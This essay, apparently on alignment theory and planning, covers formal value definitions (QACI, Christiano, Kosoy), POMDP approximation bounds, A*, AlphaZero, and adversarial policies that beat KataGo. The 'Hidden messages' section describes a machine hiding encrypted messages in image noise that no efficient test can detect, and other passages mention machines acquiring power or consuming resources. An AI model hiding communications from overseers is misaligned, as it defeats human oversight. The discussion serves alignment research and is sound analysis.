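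*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this utility function to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. That number has about 10^30 binary digits, too many for anyone to write down, but it can be estimated. According to the prime number theorem, there are about x / ln x primes below x, and for x this large the formula is off by only about one part in 10^30. The comparison is therefore encouraging if a similar shortcut exists for the simulated person's conclusions, but there is no such theorem for moral deliberation.

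### QACI and its questions to the past

Orthogonal's proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), replaces the brain description with a real event. Researchers store a file on a computer, and some time later a person stores an answer. The definition uses the answer that would have appeared if the file had contained a different question. That answer is a mathematical formula, which may refer to answers to further questions, so many short intervals can add up to a long process of reflection.

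Leake and Persson wrote the definition out in full. A computer that carried it out literally would have to do the following:

1. Go through every possible starting state of a universal quantum computer, which includes every universe that such a computer can simulate, and give each one a weight.
2. Look in each universe for the question file and for two large files of observations that help identify our own world. This means trying every pair of programs in which one reads a file out of a physical state and the other writes a different file in its place.
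3. Replace the question with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", and look for a correctly signed answer in the future of the altered world.
4. Evaluate the answer as a formula, which gives a score to each action the machine might take.
5. Combine the scores from every universe and every location of the files.

The first two steps range over infinitely many possibilities, and checking even one of them involves simulating a universe from its beginning. The pair of programs must also work for every file of the same length as the question file. If that file is one megabyte, there are about 10^2,400,000 such files. The programs must always finish, and no algorithm can check in general whether a program does. The fourth step allows any formula in the chosen mathematical language, with no limit on the computation needed to evaluate it.

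QACI scores actions instead of whole histories of the world, so the hypothetical answer must also account for each action's consequences. Leake and Persson want a real machine to make the best guess its limited abilities allow about which action would have a high score. They do not expect it to carry out any of these steps.

### Whether pointing at the values is enough

*The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 essay, defends definitions of this kind against the objection that nobody can compute them. It argues that a self-improving machine will learn what people value anyway, as part of learning about the world, so the formal goal only has to single out those values as the ones to pursue. If some process would eventually arrive at human values, a capable machine can work out where it leads without running it. On this view, such a machine would infer that its QACI score depends mostly on human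 values, and would then act on them.

People can refer to something without knowing what it is. A commenter on the essay gives the example of "the contents of the box in front of me", which identifies the contents even if nobody has looked inside. But an agent that has to act on the contents also needs a way to find out what they are.

A critic of Christiano's 2012 definition showed how a definition can identify the right values without giving the machine any usable way to find them. Suppose the designer replaces the brain scans with a *cryptographic hash* of them, a short code that is easy to compute from the scans but practically impossible to reverse. The definition then begins with a brute-force search for the scans that produce this code. It still defines the same utility function, and people can still predict that it would rank torture low, but a machine that has only the formula cannot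 predict this because it cannot recover the scans.

Christiano's original proposal allowed for a machine that could not make such predictions itself. As long as it noticed how well people predict one another, it could copy their models or ask them. The critic doubted that an early machine could form a usable model of a person, or that anyone could answer its questions without a formal definition of words like "torture".

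The hash example refutes the claim that any definition leading to the right values is sufficient. The original and hashed versions define the same function, so the difference between them must be in how much a machine can infer from each. The pointer argument therefore also needs the assumption that a machine can feasibly reason from the formula to the values. This is plausible for definitions based on real people and events, because the machine can study people directly, but nobody has shown it.

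Another commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asked how the machine would avoid a catastrophic mistake while it was still too limited to understand its goal but confident enough to act. The author expected a machine to be less prone than people to overconfidence about its own values, and gave this a 60% probability. The remaining 40% is a large chance of being wrong about a machine that would control the world. A machine that knows it is uncertain might also try to reduce the uncertainty by computing more, and a critic of the 2012 definition warned that it could use up the resources of the universe on the calculation.

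### Kosoy's condition on utility functions

Vanessa Kosoy thinks that a feasible agent can pursue only some utility functions. In an online exchange with Christiano, she considered building a good predictor of a utility function that nobody can evaluate. Such a predictor always exists in her framework, but in general it needs a file of precomputed results that takes as much computation to produce as the function itself. The agent could be small and fast, but building it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

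The exception she proposed is a class of functions she calls *generatable*, for which someone can efficiently produce inputs together with outputs that are correct, or correct on average. A function can be generatable even when computing the output for a given input is very hard. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a 600-digit number, but easy to choose two 300-digit primes, multiply them, and record the product as the question and the primes as the answer. A learning program can train on any number of such pairs.

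Christiano pointed out that a good predictor is not enough to train an agent. An agent chooses its own outputs, so training it requires scoring outputs that may look nothing like the prepared examples. Even the most accurate efficient predictor may fail to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. Kosoy agreed and strengthened her condition to require an efficient program that generates a situation, waits for the agent's response, and then gives an estimate of the response's utility that is correct on average.

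She suggested how learning human values could meet this condition. The designer randomly picks a utility function that is easy to score, simulates an agent that pursues it, and shows the learner how that agent behaves. The learner has to infer the agent's utility function and act on it, and the designer can score the result because she knows the function. After enough training, the learner watches real people and infers what they want.

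Christiano objected that the simulated agents and worlds would have to be as complex as people in the real world, or the training would not carry over. But anyone who could simulate such minds would already have a powerful AI system, and he expected powerful AI to arrive before those simulations. Kosoy answered that the simulated agents need only be as complex as the learner's own model of a person. Christiano thought this would not be complex enough, because the learner must be unable to tell the simulated agents from real people, and it can recognize abilities it lacks. For example, it can check someone's solution to a Sudoku puzzle even if it could not have solved the puzzle itself.

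Kosoy suggested that the simulation could start from the solution and build the puzzle around it, giving the simulated person a hidden answer sheet. This works for Sudoku and factoring. Christiano replied that it would not work for random SAT formulas, because formulas built around a known solution look different from random ones. He also observed that Kosoy's results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so little can be inferred from them about a particular system trained on examples much simpler than the real case.

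Kosoy's condition suits training, since a training program must be able to score what the agent does. But she makes the broader claim that an agent cannot feasibly pursue a utility function outside some such class. She offered this as a working hypothesis and allowed that a larger class might also be feasible. The exchange does not contain a proof that no larger class is feasible.

### Hidden messages, and trying without a score

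Christiano worried mainly that even a complete description of a utility function may be useless for scoring actions. Suppose somebody strongly objects to any output that contains a hidden message. A machine can encrypt a message and hide it in what looks like random noise in a photograph. If the encryption is good, no efficient test can distinguish this photograph from an innocent one. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. The utility function is clear, and policies whose programs are written to hide messages are obviously bad according to it, but nobody can score the outputs.

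This utility function seems to fall outside Kosoy's class, because the efficient scoring program she requires would have to detect the messages. The example is therefore strong evidence that people can care about things for which no training signal based on outputs exists. Christiano was not fully satisfied with it, because hiding a message takes more work than producing random noise, so a machine is unlikely to learn to do it without being rewarded for it. In another of his examples, about producing something new, the bad output is easier to produce, but the score is only somewhat harder to compute than the output. He did not know of an example in which the bad output is easier to produce and the score is much harder to compute.

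The two also disagreed about what people can do. Christiano argued that a person can adopt an abstract goal that she cannot evaluate, such as maximizing the output of some elaborate process of reflection, and try her best to achieve it, while still protecting herself and acquiring resources as competently as anyone else. He granted that no optimal predictor of the goal exists and that there is no obvious way to train a machine on it, which made him pessimistic about abstract goals. But he thought an honest effort would be enough, because the agent needs to be close to optimal only on practical short-term problems.

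Kosoy replied that people can do this only for very special goals. We learn to judge which mathematical statements are true by seeing proofs and refutations, so we guess well only when a statement has a short proof or refutation, and very badly when the statement is arbitrary. By the same reasoning, a person trying to maximize the output of a vast computation would do little better than chance unless something about it was easy to deduce.

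People can pursue goals they cannot measure, such as doing what they would approve of after long reflection, but nobody can check how well they succeed. The practical skills Christiano mentions, protecting oneself and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. Even if a machine did both very well, its designers would not know whether it was trying to maximize the right function.

Christiano later became more doubtful about his 2012 definition. He worried that a machine might be able to acquire power, and so become dangerous, before it could reason about such an abstract utility function. He also worried, to a lesser extent, that simulated people in such a strange situation might reach different conclusions from real people, or simply bad ones.

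In a newer version, he defined utility through questions that should be easier for a powerful machine to answer. People living in the real world under the machine's protection say what they want to happen next. The machine has to predict their answers and the consequences of its actions, which it must do anyway to acquire influence. Judgements about the distant future pass through a chain of such people, each consulting a slightly later one.

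This removes most of the vast computation, but it relies on people noticing when things have gone wrong. They may realize too late that the machine has failed to secure the resources they need. They might also be reluctant to report a past mistake if correcting it would mean their own world never came about. Christiano did not see a clear way to handle this.

### Utility functions that no program can compute

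Kosoy's condition is about efficient computation, but Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent's utility function need not be computable even with unlimited time. His example is an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. Each course of the world can be written as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for each day the agent pushes the button and a 0 for each day it doesn't. A program can search the string for a 1 and output 10 when it finds one. If the string is all zeros, the program searches forever and never outputs −10.

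A program can read only finitely many of the digits describing a history before it answers, so some finite part of the history must nearly determine the value of a computable utility function. This rules out many goals about what eventually happens.

Demski solves this by assigning expected utilities to events, such as "I push the button tomorrow", without assigning utilities to complete courses of the world. The expected utility of an event must equal the average of the expected utilities of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory that works this way.

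For example, suppose the agent gives probability 1/4 to pushing the button on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pushing it. Its expected utility is 0 at the start. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push falls to 1/3 and its expected utility falls to −3.3. After two days without a push, the probability is 1/5 and the expected utility is −6. Each update is simple arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility function. The agent knows that pushing now is worth 10, so it pushes at once.

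A reviewer of the essay showed that whether the expected utility can be computed depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. Suppose someone draws a random computer program at the start, and a mechanism pushes the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. This world is easy to simulate for any number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pushed equals the probability that a random program stops, which no algorithm can compute, so the expected utility is uncomputable too.

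A goal of this type may also have no optimal policy. If pushing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pushing it is worth −10, then waiting one more day is always slightly better, but waiting forever is the worst choice. Demski prefers a framework called logical induction, in which an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that no efficient bettor can exploit without limit. He acknowledges that such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while remaining confident that it would eventually do so, and that expected utilities can be extremely hard to compute when the agent's beliefs are complicated. His argument removes one requirement on utility functions but does not reduce the computation needed to pursue vast ones like QACI.

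Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* argues that a realistic theory should represent humans, other animals and existing algorithms with computable probabilities and utilities, because they probably cannot do anything a computer could not. This conflicts with Demski less than it seems to, because Lopez-Wild requires an algorithm for the utility of an event or a gamble, and Demski's agent has such an algorithm in the simple button example.

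A designer who starts with a formal goal needs a procedure that produces the preferences the goal implies. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. As Lopez-Wild explains, many decision theorists take this to mean that the agent need not calculate anything. But the theorem doesn't give the designer the needed procedure, because it starts from the preferences and derives the utility function from them.

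### Agreeing on values by exchanging messages

People could instead tell the machine what they want, one matter at a time. Today's developers do something similar when they train a model to predict people's ratings. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studied how many messages this could take if both the people and the machines were fully rational and had unlimited computing power.

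In this framework, N agents discuss M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of up to D possible states of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expectations for every objective lie within ε of each other. Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²)

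For two agents and one objective, this comes to about D + 1/(ε²δ²). With ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term is 10,000. If 20 yes/no facts describe the task, D is about a million. With 100 facts, D is about 10^30, and the protocol is infeasible. An earlier result by Scott Aaronson shows that D matters because the agents start from different beliefs. Two agents who start from the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 in this example, however many states there are.

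The first formula is an upper bound, so a better protocol might need fewer messages. But Nayebi also proves a lower bound, so no protocol can avoid the growth when the number of objectives or agents becomes exponentially large. A list of 2^50 objectives is therefore too long to settle by discussion, even for agents that reason perfectly. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, the bounds become exponentially worse in the number of states, objectives and agents.

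These results apply to objectives in general, and human values may have more structure. If a few principles settle most questions, people could communicate those principles instead of the individual cases. Nayebi likewise thinks agreement is more feasible when the agents can avoid dealing with the whole space of possible tasks. A definition like QACI is an extreme case, in which a few pages of mathematics settle every objective at once. People then have to communicate very little, but the machine has to work out from those pages everything they would otherwise have told it.

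## Approximate planning that keeps a proven bound

An *approximation guarantee* is a proof that a method's result lies within a stated distance of the optimum on every instance. If the usual conjectures about complexity classes are right, no fast method can have such a guarantee for all POMDPs. The methods that do have one either may take exponential time or apply only to certain kinds of world or policy.

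### Sampling a small part of the future

A simulator is often easier to get than a table of probabilities. It takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to plan in an MDP with nothing else. Their algorithm estimates the value of a state with h steps left as follows:

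1. For each action, run the simulator C times from this state and collect the next states.
2. Estimate the value of each next state in the same way, with h − 1 steps left. With no steps left, the value is 0.
3. For each action, average these estimates, multiply by the discount factor γ and add the immediate reward.
4. Take the highest result as the value of the state.

The agent takes the action with the highest result for its present state, then starts again from wherever it ends up.

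In the sand-castle problem with two steps left and no moat, the true chance of getting a castle is 7/16 if the agent builds first and 3/8 if it digs first. Suppose the algorithm uses only four samples per action. Building produces a castle once and fails three times, and four more builds from each of those failures succeed once, once and not at all. The estimate for building is (1 + ¼ + ¼ + 0)/4 = 3/8. Digging produces a moat three times and fails once. Four builds from each moat succeed 2, 3 and 2 times, and four builds without a moat succeed once, so the estimate for digging is (2/4 + 3/4 + 2/4 + 1/4)/4 = 1/2. The agent therefore digs, which lowers its true chance of success by 1/16. Telling the two actions apart reliably would take about 1,900 samples of each, even if the values one step later were known exactly.

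The required number of samples does not depend on how many states the world has, just as when estimating the value of a single policy. Sampling errors at each level pass up to the level above, but discounting shrinks them at each step, so their total stays bounded.

The algorithm calls the simulator up to C times for each of the k actions in every state it considers, so looking H steps ahead takes about (kC)^H calls. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.5, the total reward is at most 2. To guarantee a policy within 0.5 of the best, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues require H = 6 and C of about 545,000, or about 10^36 calls per decision. Sampling less at deeper levels reduces this to roughly its square root, 10^18. The backward calculation on a full table would take less computation for any world with fewer than about 10^8 states, but would be infeasible for one with 10^30.

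In the worst case, a planner that can only query a simulator needs a number of calls that grows exponentially with the horizon H. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which every step offers two choices and only one of the 2^H end points carries a reward, so the planner has to search for it. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, H is about 458, and the search takes on the order of 10^138 calls. Reading the simulator's code may not help much, because finding the reward can amount to solving SAT.

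### Backups at sampled beliefs

Sparse sampling requires the agent to see the full state. When part of the state is hidden, the planner has to work with belief states, and a common approach is to compute values at only some of them. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) presents a version of this approach called *point-based value iteration*.

With 2 actions, 3 observations and 100 surviving policy trees, an exact algorithm may have to evaluate 2 million candidates for the next round. A point-based method picks, say, 100 beliefs and finds the best new tree for each, a step called a *backup*. For each action and each possible observation, the method chooses the best of the 100 old trees to continue with, which takes 600 comparisons per belief and 60,000 in all. It then keeps at most 100 new trees.

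The result may be wrong at beliefs the planner did not sample, but values cannot change very fast between nearby beliefs. Measure the distance between two beliefs by adding up the differences in the probabilities they give to each state. Let δ be the largest distance from any belief the agent could reach to the nearest sampled one. Then

error ≤ (R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards for one step. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the largest amount by which two plans can differ in value. The other comes from the errors of successive backups, which add up like a discounted sum of rewards. The table shows the effect for rewards between 0 and 1.

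| Discount factor | Largest possible total reward | Error bound if δ = 0.01 | δ needed for an error of 1% of the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.00001 |

At γ = 0.99, a sample of beliefs that looks dense gives an error bound as large as the whole range of possible values, which makes the bound uninformative. Reducing the bound to 1% of that range takes about 10,000 sampled beliefs with two states, and more than 10^37 with 11 states if the agent could reach every belief.

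An agent usually reaches far fewer beliefs. Pineau and colleagues handled problems with around 1,000 states, including a robot's search for a missing person, and sometimes needed fewer beliefs than there were states. With so few beliefs, the bound is probably useless, and the evidence that the policies are good comes from testing them.

### Bounds from above and below

A planner can also measure its own error as it goes. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) presents HSVI, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value for every belief. The lower bound starts from the value of repeating a single action and always getting that action's worst reward. The upper bound starts from the value the agent could achieve if it saw the full state.

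Take the doctor who must choose between two drugs, one worth 10 and the other −20, and can first order one test that costs 1 and is right 80% of the time. Suppose she gives illness A probability 0.6. HSVI would proceed roughly like this:

1. At the start, the lower bound is −20 (the wrong drug) and the upper bound is 10 (the right drug every time).
2. A first update shows that giving drug A at once is worth −2. Testing is worth at most 10 − 1 = 9. The bounds are now −2 and 9.
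3. Testing has the highest upper bound, so HSVI examines what happens after each result. If the test names A, the best drug is worth 5.71 on average, and if it names B, 1.82. These results have probabilities 0.56 and 0.44, so testing is worth 4 − 1 = 3. Both bounds are now 3.

HSVI always explores the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is suboptimal, further search will lower its upper bound until another action's is higher. If HSVI instead chose the action with the highest lower bound, it could keep choosing a suboptimal action forever, because more search only raises that bound.

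A user can stop HSVI at any time, and the policy it returns will fall short of the optimum by at most the gap between the two bounds at the starting belief. If the doctor stopped after the second step, she would give drug A and know that she was losing at most 11, though the true loss would be 5. A large gap can mean that the policy is poor or that the upper bound is still too optimistic, and she can't tell which from the gap alone.

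Closing the gap can take a very long time. With two actions, two observations, γ = 0.95 and a starting gap of 20, HSVI is only guaranteed to bring the gap down to 0.2 within about 2 · 10^56 updates. Smith and Simmons report that it is much faster in practice. They tested it on a simulated rover that has to find out which of eight rocks are worth sampling, a problem with 12,545 states. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) reports that a later version ran up to a thousand times faster.

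These guarantees depend on discounting. Suppose an agent wants to reach a good state eventually and can wait without changing anything. The upper bound on its chance of success starts at 1. Waiting leaves the agent's belief unchanged, so each update for waiting just copies the current bound, which never falls below 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the same updates would lower it to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) addresses this by periodically recomputing the upper bounds for all the explored beliefs together. No such repair can work for every problem, because no algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a good state in all POMDPs. The bounds remain correct, but the gap between them may never close.

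### Observations that reveal enough

Planning also becomes easier if every observation reveals something about the hidden state. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi make this precise with a constant, here called κ. For any two beliefs about the state, the resulting probabilities for the next observation must differ by at least κ times as much as the beliefs do. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has κ = 1/2. The doctor's test would have κ = 0.6 if she received a free result at every step.

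Under this condition, if two observers start with different beliefs and then see the same actions and observations, their beliefs grow closer on average, and the bound on the difference shrinks exponentially with time. Old information therefore matters less and less, so the planner can assume that the agent knew nothing until L steps ago and base each action on only the last L actions and observations. The backward calculation then runs over these short windows instead of whole histories. With |O| observations and |A| actions, this takes time on the order of (|O| · |A|)^L.

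The window L grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the horizon and the required accuracy, so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of steps to it. The resulting running time is *quasipolynomial*, which means it grows faster than a polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. But the constants are enormous. With κ = 1/2, 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 steps and a tolerated loss of 1% of the largest possible total, the better of the paper's two proofs requires a window of about 14 million steps, so the window covers the whole history. Much shorter windows may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

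Golowich and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method exists under this condition if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. As in the 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, the agent must set n variables to make a hidden clause true, but here it also has a sensor that usually shows noise. Occasionally the sensor shows only noise for a whole round, and the agent then has to satisfy the clause without knowing which one it is. They repeat the round enough times that such a round almost certainly occurs. For a fixed κ, the resulting POMDP has size roughly 2^√n. A polynomial-time planner would therefore solve SAT in about 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c, far faster than the hypothesis allows. If OpenAI's reported refutation of the hypothesis is correct, this argument no longer works, but the refutation would not by itself provide a faster planner.

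It is not enough for every two states to produce different signals. Suppose there are four signals, and the hidden fact is whether the world is of type A or B. Chance draws a subtype anew at each step:

- A1 produces signal 1 or 2, and A2 produces 3 or 4.
- B1 produces signal 1 or 3, and B2 produces 2 or 4.

Any two of these states produce different signals on average. But if the subtypes are equally likely, both A and B produce all four signals equally often, so the agent never learns the type. Golowich and colleagues use a larger version of this example to show that planning stays hard under the weaker condition.

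They left open whether a condition on several observations taken together would be enough. The more recent results on revealing POMDPs and on Fijalkow and colleagues' posterior-deterministic POMDPs cover goals without a deadline, but their main theorems don't guarantee comparable speed.

### Limiting the agent's memory

A designer could instead consider only policies with little memory, which are at least short enough to write down. The simplest such policy draws every action from the same probability distribution, regardless of what has been observed. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that finding the best such distribution is NP-hard.

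The proof starts from a graph in which every node has three neighbours. Each action names a node, and the agent receives a penalty if it names the same node as in the previous step or a neighbour of that node. Since the agent draws each action independently, its average penalty depends on the probability that two random draws are equal or adjacent. It minimizes this probability by spreading its choices evenly over the largest set of nodes with no two adjacent. If that set has 20 nodes, the probability is 1/20. Finding the lowest possible penalty therefore gives the size of the largest such set, which is NP-hard to compute.

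An agent with one bit of memory could avoid almost all of the penalty by alternating between two nodes that are not neighbours, and such a pair is easy to find. Restricting memory can therefore make the best policy both worse and harder to find. The proof applies to finding the exact optimum, and Vlassis and colleagues leave open how hard it is to approximate the best randomized policy.

Limiting an agent's memory removes undecidability. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) compares limited and unlimited memory for an agent whose goal is to eventually reach a good state.

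| Question | Any policy | A fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent be certain of success? | EXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Can it come arbitrarily close to certainty? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| Can it succeed with at least a given probability? | Undecidable | As hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities |

Randomness can partly replace memory. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, an agent that sees nothing must commit to succeed, but fails if it commits before a hidden change. Suppose the change happens with probability 1/2 at each step of waiting. Without memory or randomness, the agent either always waits or commits at once, and fails either way. If it commits with probability 0.01 at each step, it succeeds about 98% of the time. Lowering that probability to 0.001 raises its success rate to about 99.8%.

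The best policy within a restricted class may still be far worse than the best policy overall. Comparing its value with an upper bound that applies to all policies limits how much worse it can be. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013) describes a search that repeatedly improves a small controller, uses the controller's value as a lower bound on the optimal value, and computes an upper bound from a tree of possible futures. For discounted problems, expanding the tree and letting the controller grow can make the gap between the bounds as small as desired.

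### What such a bound certifies

Each of these bounds limits how far a plan's value can be from the optimum under the given world model and utility function. In the doctor's case, HSVI closes the gap completely and certifies that testing first is optimal, with a value of 3. But if the test is actually right only 60% of the time, testing first is worth 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 20 − 1 = −3, and giving drug A at once, worth −2, would be better. HSVI's calculation would not reveal this mistake, because it relies on the test accuracy given in the model.

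The methods also need rewards they can compute. Kearns and colleagues note that their results extend to rewards with random noise, so estimates of the utility that are correct on average would be enough. Nobody knows how to produce even such estimates for a definition like QACI.

A designer can check one of the remaining assumptions, the condition on observations, for a model of the whole world, and it fails. If two states of the world produce the same signals, κ is zero, and this happens if even a single encrypted file could have either of two contents. The condition also requires at least as many possible signals as states, which an agent much smaller than the world cannot have. A designer could merge states that the agent cannot tell apart, but only if the difference never affects the utility, and it could if the file might contain the design of a weapon.

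To calculate the error bound for point-based value iteration, the designer would have to know how far any reachable belief can lie from the nearest sampled one, and there may be too many reachable beliefs to check. HSVI avoids this problem by computing the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the optimal value as it runs. Its guarantee requires only a correct model, bounded rewards and a discount factor, but discounting gives less weight to later rewards, which may conflict with what the designer values.

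The model's accuracy is the hardest assumption to check, because small errors add up. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a suitably matched simulation diverges from reality with probability at most 0.001 at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of a divergence could be as high as 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, so the predicted value of a policy could be wrong by 0.63. A proof that the policy is within 0.01 of the model's optimum would then guarantee very little about how well it does in the world. To show that the error is smaller, the designer would have to test the model in the situations the policy would bring about, some of which may never have occurred before.

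## Heuristic search and learned policies

Most planners in practical use examine only a small part of the possible futures. They choose which part with a *heuristic*, a rule or estimate that guides search. A heuristic alone does not guarantee a result near the optimum, but some search algorithms can if the heuristic meets a simple condition. When the heuristic is a trained neural network, proving that it meets this condition is usually impossible in practice.

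### A* and its relatives

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the A* algorithm in 1968. It finds the cheapest plan in a world where every action has one known result. For each state s that it reaches, it adds the cost so far, g(s), to an estimate of the cost still to come, h(s):

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

At each step A* extends the partial plan with the lowest f, and it stops when that plan has reached the goal.

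In a problem with three toy blocks, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Suppose h counts the goal facts that are still false, so it is 2 at the start. Moving B onto C makes one of them true, so this plan has f = 1 + 1 = 2 and A* tries it first. But A is now at the bottom of the pile, and the only possible move is to take B off again. Moving C to the table first gives f = 1 + 2 = 3. A* returns to this option, and moving B onto C and then A onto B completes the shortest plan.

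A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost. The one above is admissible because each move can make at most one goal fact true. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a plan with the lowest possible cost. Suppose it were about to return a plan with cost 12 when one with cost 10 exists. Some initial part of the cost-10 plan would still be on its list, with an f of at most 10, so A* would have extended that plan instead.

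This guarantee doesn't cover speed. An estimate of zero everywhere is admissible, but A* then examines every state that is closer to the start than the goal is. Even a perfect estimate doesn't help with the binary counter that Bäckström and Jonsson described, because with 60 facts, its only plan has about 10^18 steps.

*Weighted A** trades some plan quality for speed. It multiplies the estimate by a number w above 1, so f(s) = g(s) + w · h(s), and the search heads more directly for the goal. If the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 10 and w is 1.5, every initial part of that plan has an f of at most 15, so the algorithm cannot return a plan with a cost above 15. For any w, the returned plan's cost is at most w times the minimum. *Greedy best-first search* ignores the cost so far and uses h alone. It has no such bound, though any plan it returns reaches the goal in the model.

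Researchers can also train a network to predict the remaining cost from problems they have already solved. The network usually overestimates the cost from some states and underestimates it from others, so it is not admissible. If someone could prove that it never overestimates by more than a factor of w, A* would again return a plan within that factor of the optimal cost. But training measures the average error over a sample of states, and a single large overestimate can make A* miss the optimal plan. Suppose the optimal plan costs 10 and passes through a state whose true remaining cost is 5, but the network predicts 50. That state then has f = 5 + 50 = 55, and A* may return a plan that costs nearly 55.

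### Acting on an estimated value function

In a world with chance, the corresponding estimate is a value function. An agent can look one step ahead and take the action with the highest reward plus discounted estimated value of the next state. Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved in 1994 how much this can lose in an MDP. If the estimate is within e of the true optimal value in every state, then

loss ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ)

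When the agent compares two actions, its estimate for each can be wrong by up to γe, so the one it picks can be worse than the other by up to 2γe. It can make this mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of the losses gives the formula.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total reward is at most 100. With estimates accurate to within 1% of that range, e is 1 and the bound is 198. No policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require estimates accurate to about 0.005% of the range.

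Losses of this size can really happen. Suppose an agent earns 0.51 per step while it stays where it is. If it leaves, it earns 1 on that step and every step afterwards. The best possible total is 100 from either place. Let the estimated values be 100.25 for the first place and 99.75 for the second, so that each is wrong by a quarter of a point. The agent compares

- staying: 0.51 + 0.99 · 100.25 = 99.7575
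- leaving: 1 + 0.99 · 99.75 = 99.7525

It therefore stays, makes the same comparison at every later step, and earns 51 in total. If each estimate were wrong by 0.51, the agent would stay even if staying earned nothing.

Searching further ahead reduces the worst-case loss, because discounting shrinks the errors at the end of the search. If the agent searches k steps exactly before using value estimates with error at most e, the bound on the loss is 2γ^k e / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the bound first drops below 100 at k = 69, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires k = 528. With two actions per step, a search of 69 steps covers about 6 · 10^20 action sequences.

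### How AlphaZero searches

Programs that combine search with learned estimates avoid most of this work by looking at only a few continuations. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each move, and an estimate of who will win. A *Monte Carlo tree search* uses both to choose a move:

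1. Start from the present position and follow the most promising moves until the search reaches a position it has not examined before.
2. Run the network on that position and store its outputs.
3. Add the estimated result to the running average of every move on the path.
4. Repeat a fixed number of times, then play a move that the search chose often.

To decide which move to follow from position s, the search gives each move a the score

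Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. One move has probability 0.9, an average result of 0.50 and 90 tries, so its score is about 0.60. Another has probability 0.1, an average result of 0.60 and 10 tries, so its score is about 0.69. The search tries the second move next, although the network gave it a much lower probability.

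After each game of self-play, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the moves the search rated best and its estimates match the actual result. The improved network makes later searches better. Most of the computation therefore happens before the first real game. For some POMDPs, however, a network of moderate size probably cannot represent an optimal policy.

The search can miss a good move for a long time if the network gives it a low probability. In the example above, an untried move with probability 0.001 and a starting average of 0 has a score of 0.01. If the best competing score stays near 0.6, the search will not try this move until it has visited the position about 360,000 times.

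### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Some idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Programs trained by self-play in practice have no such guarantee. Wang, Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained *adversarial policies*, opponents that learn only to beat one program. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies.

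Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game gave the adversary more points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

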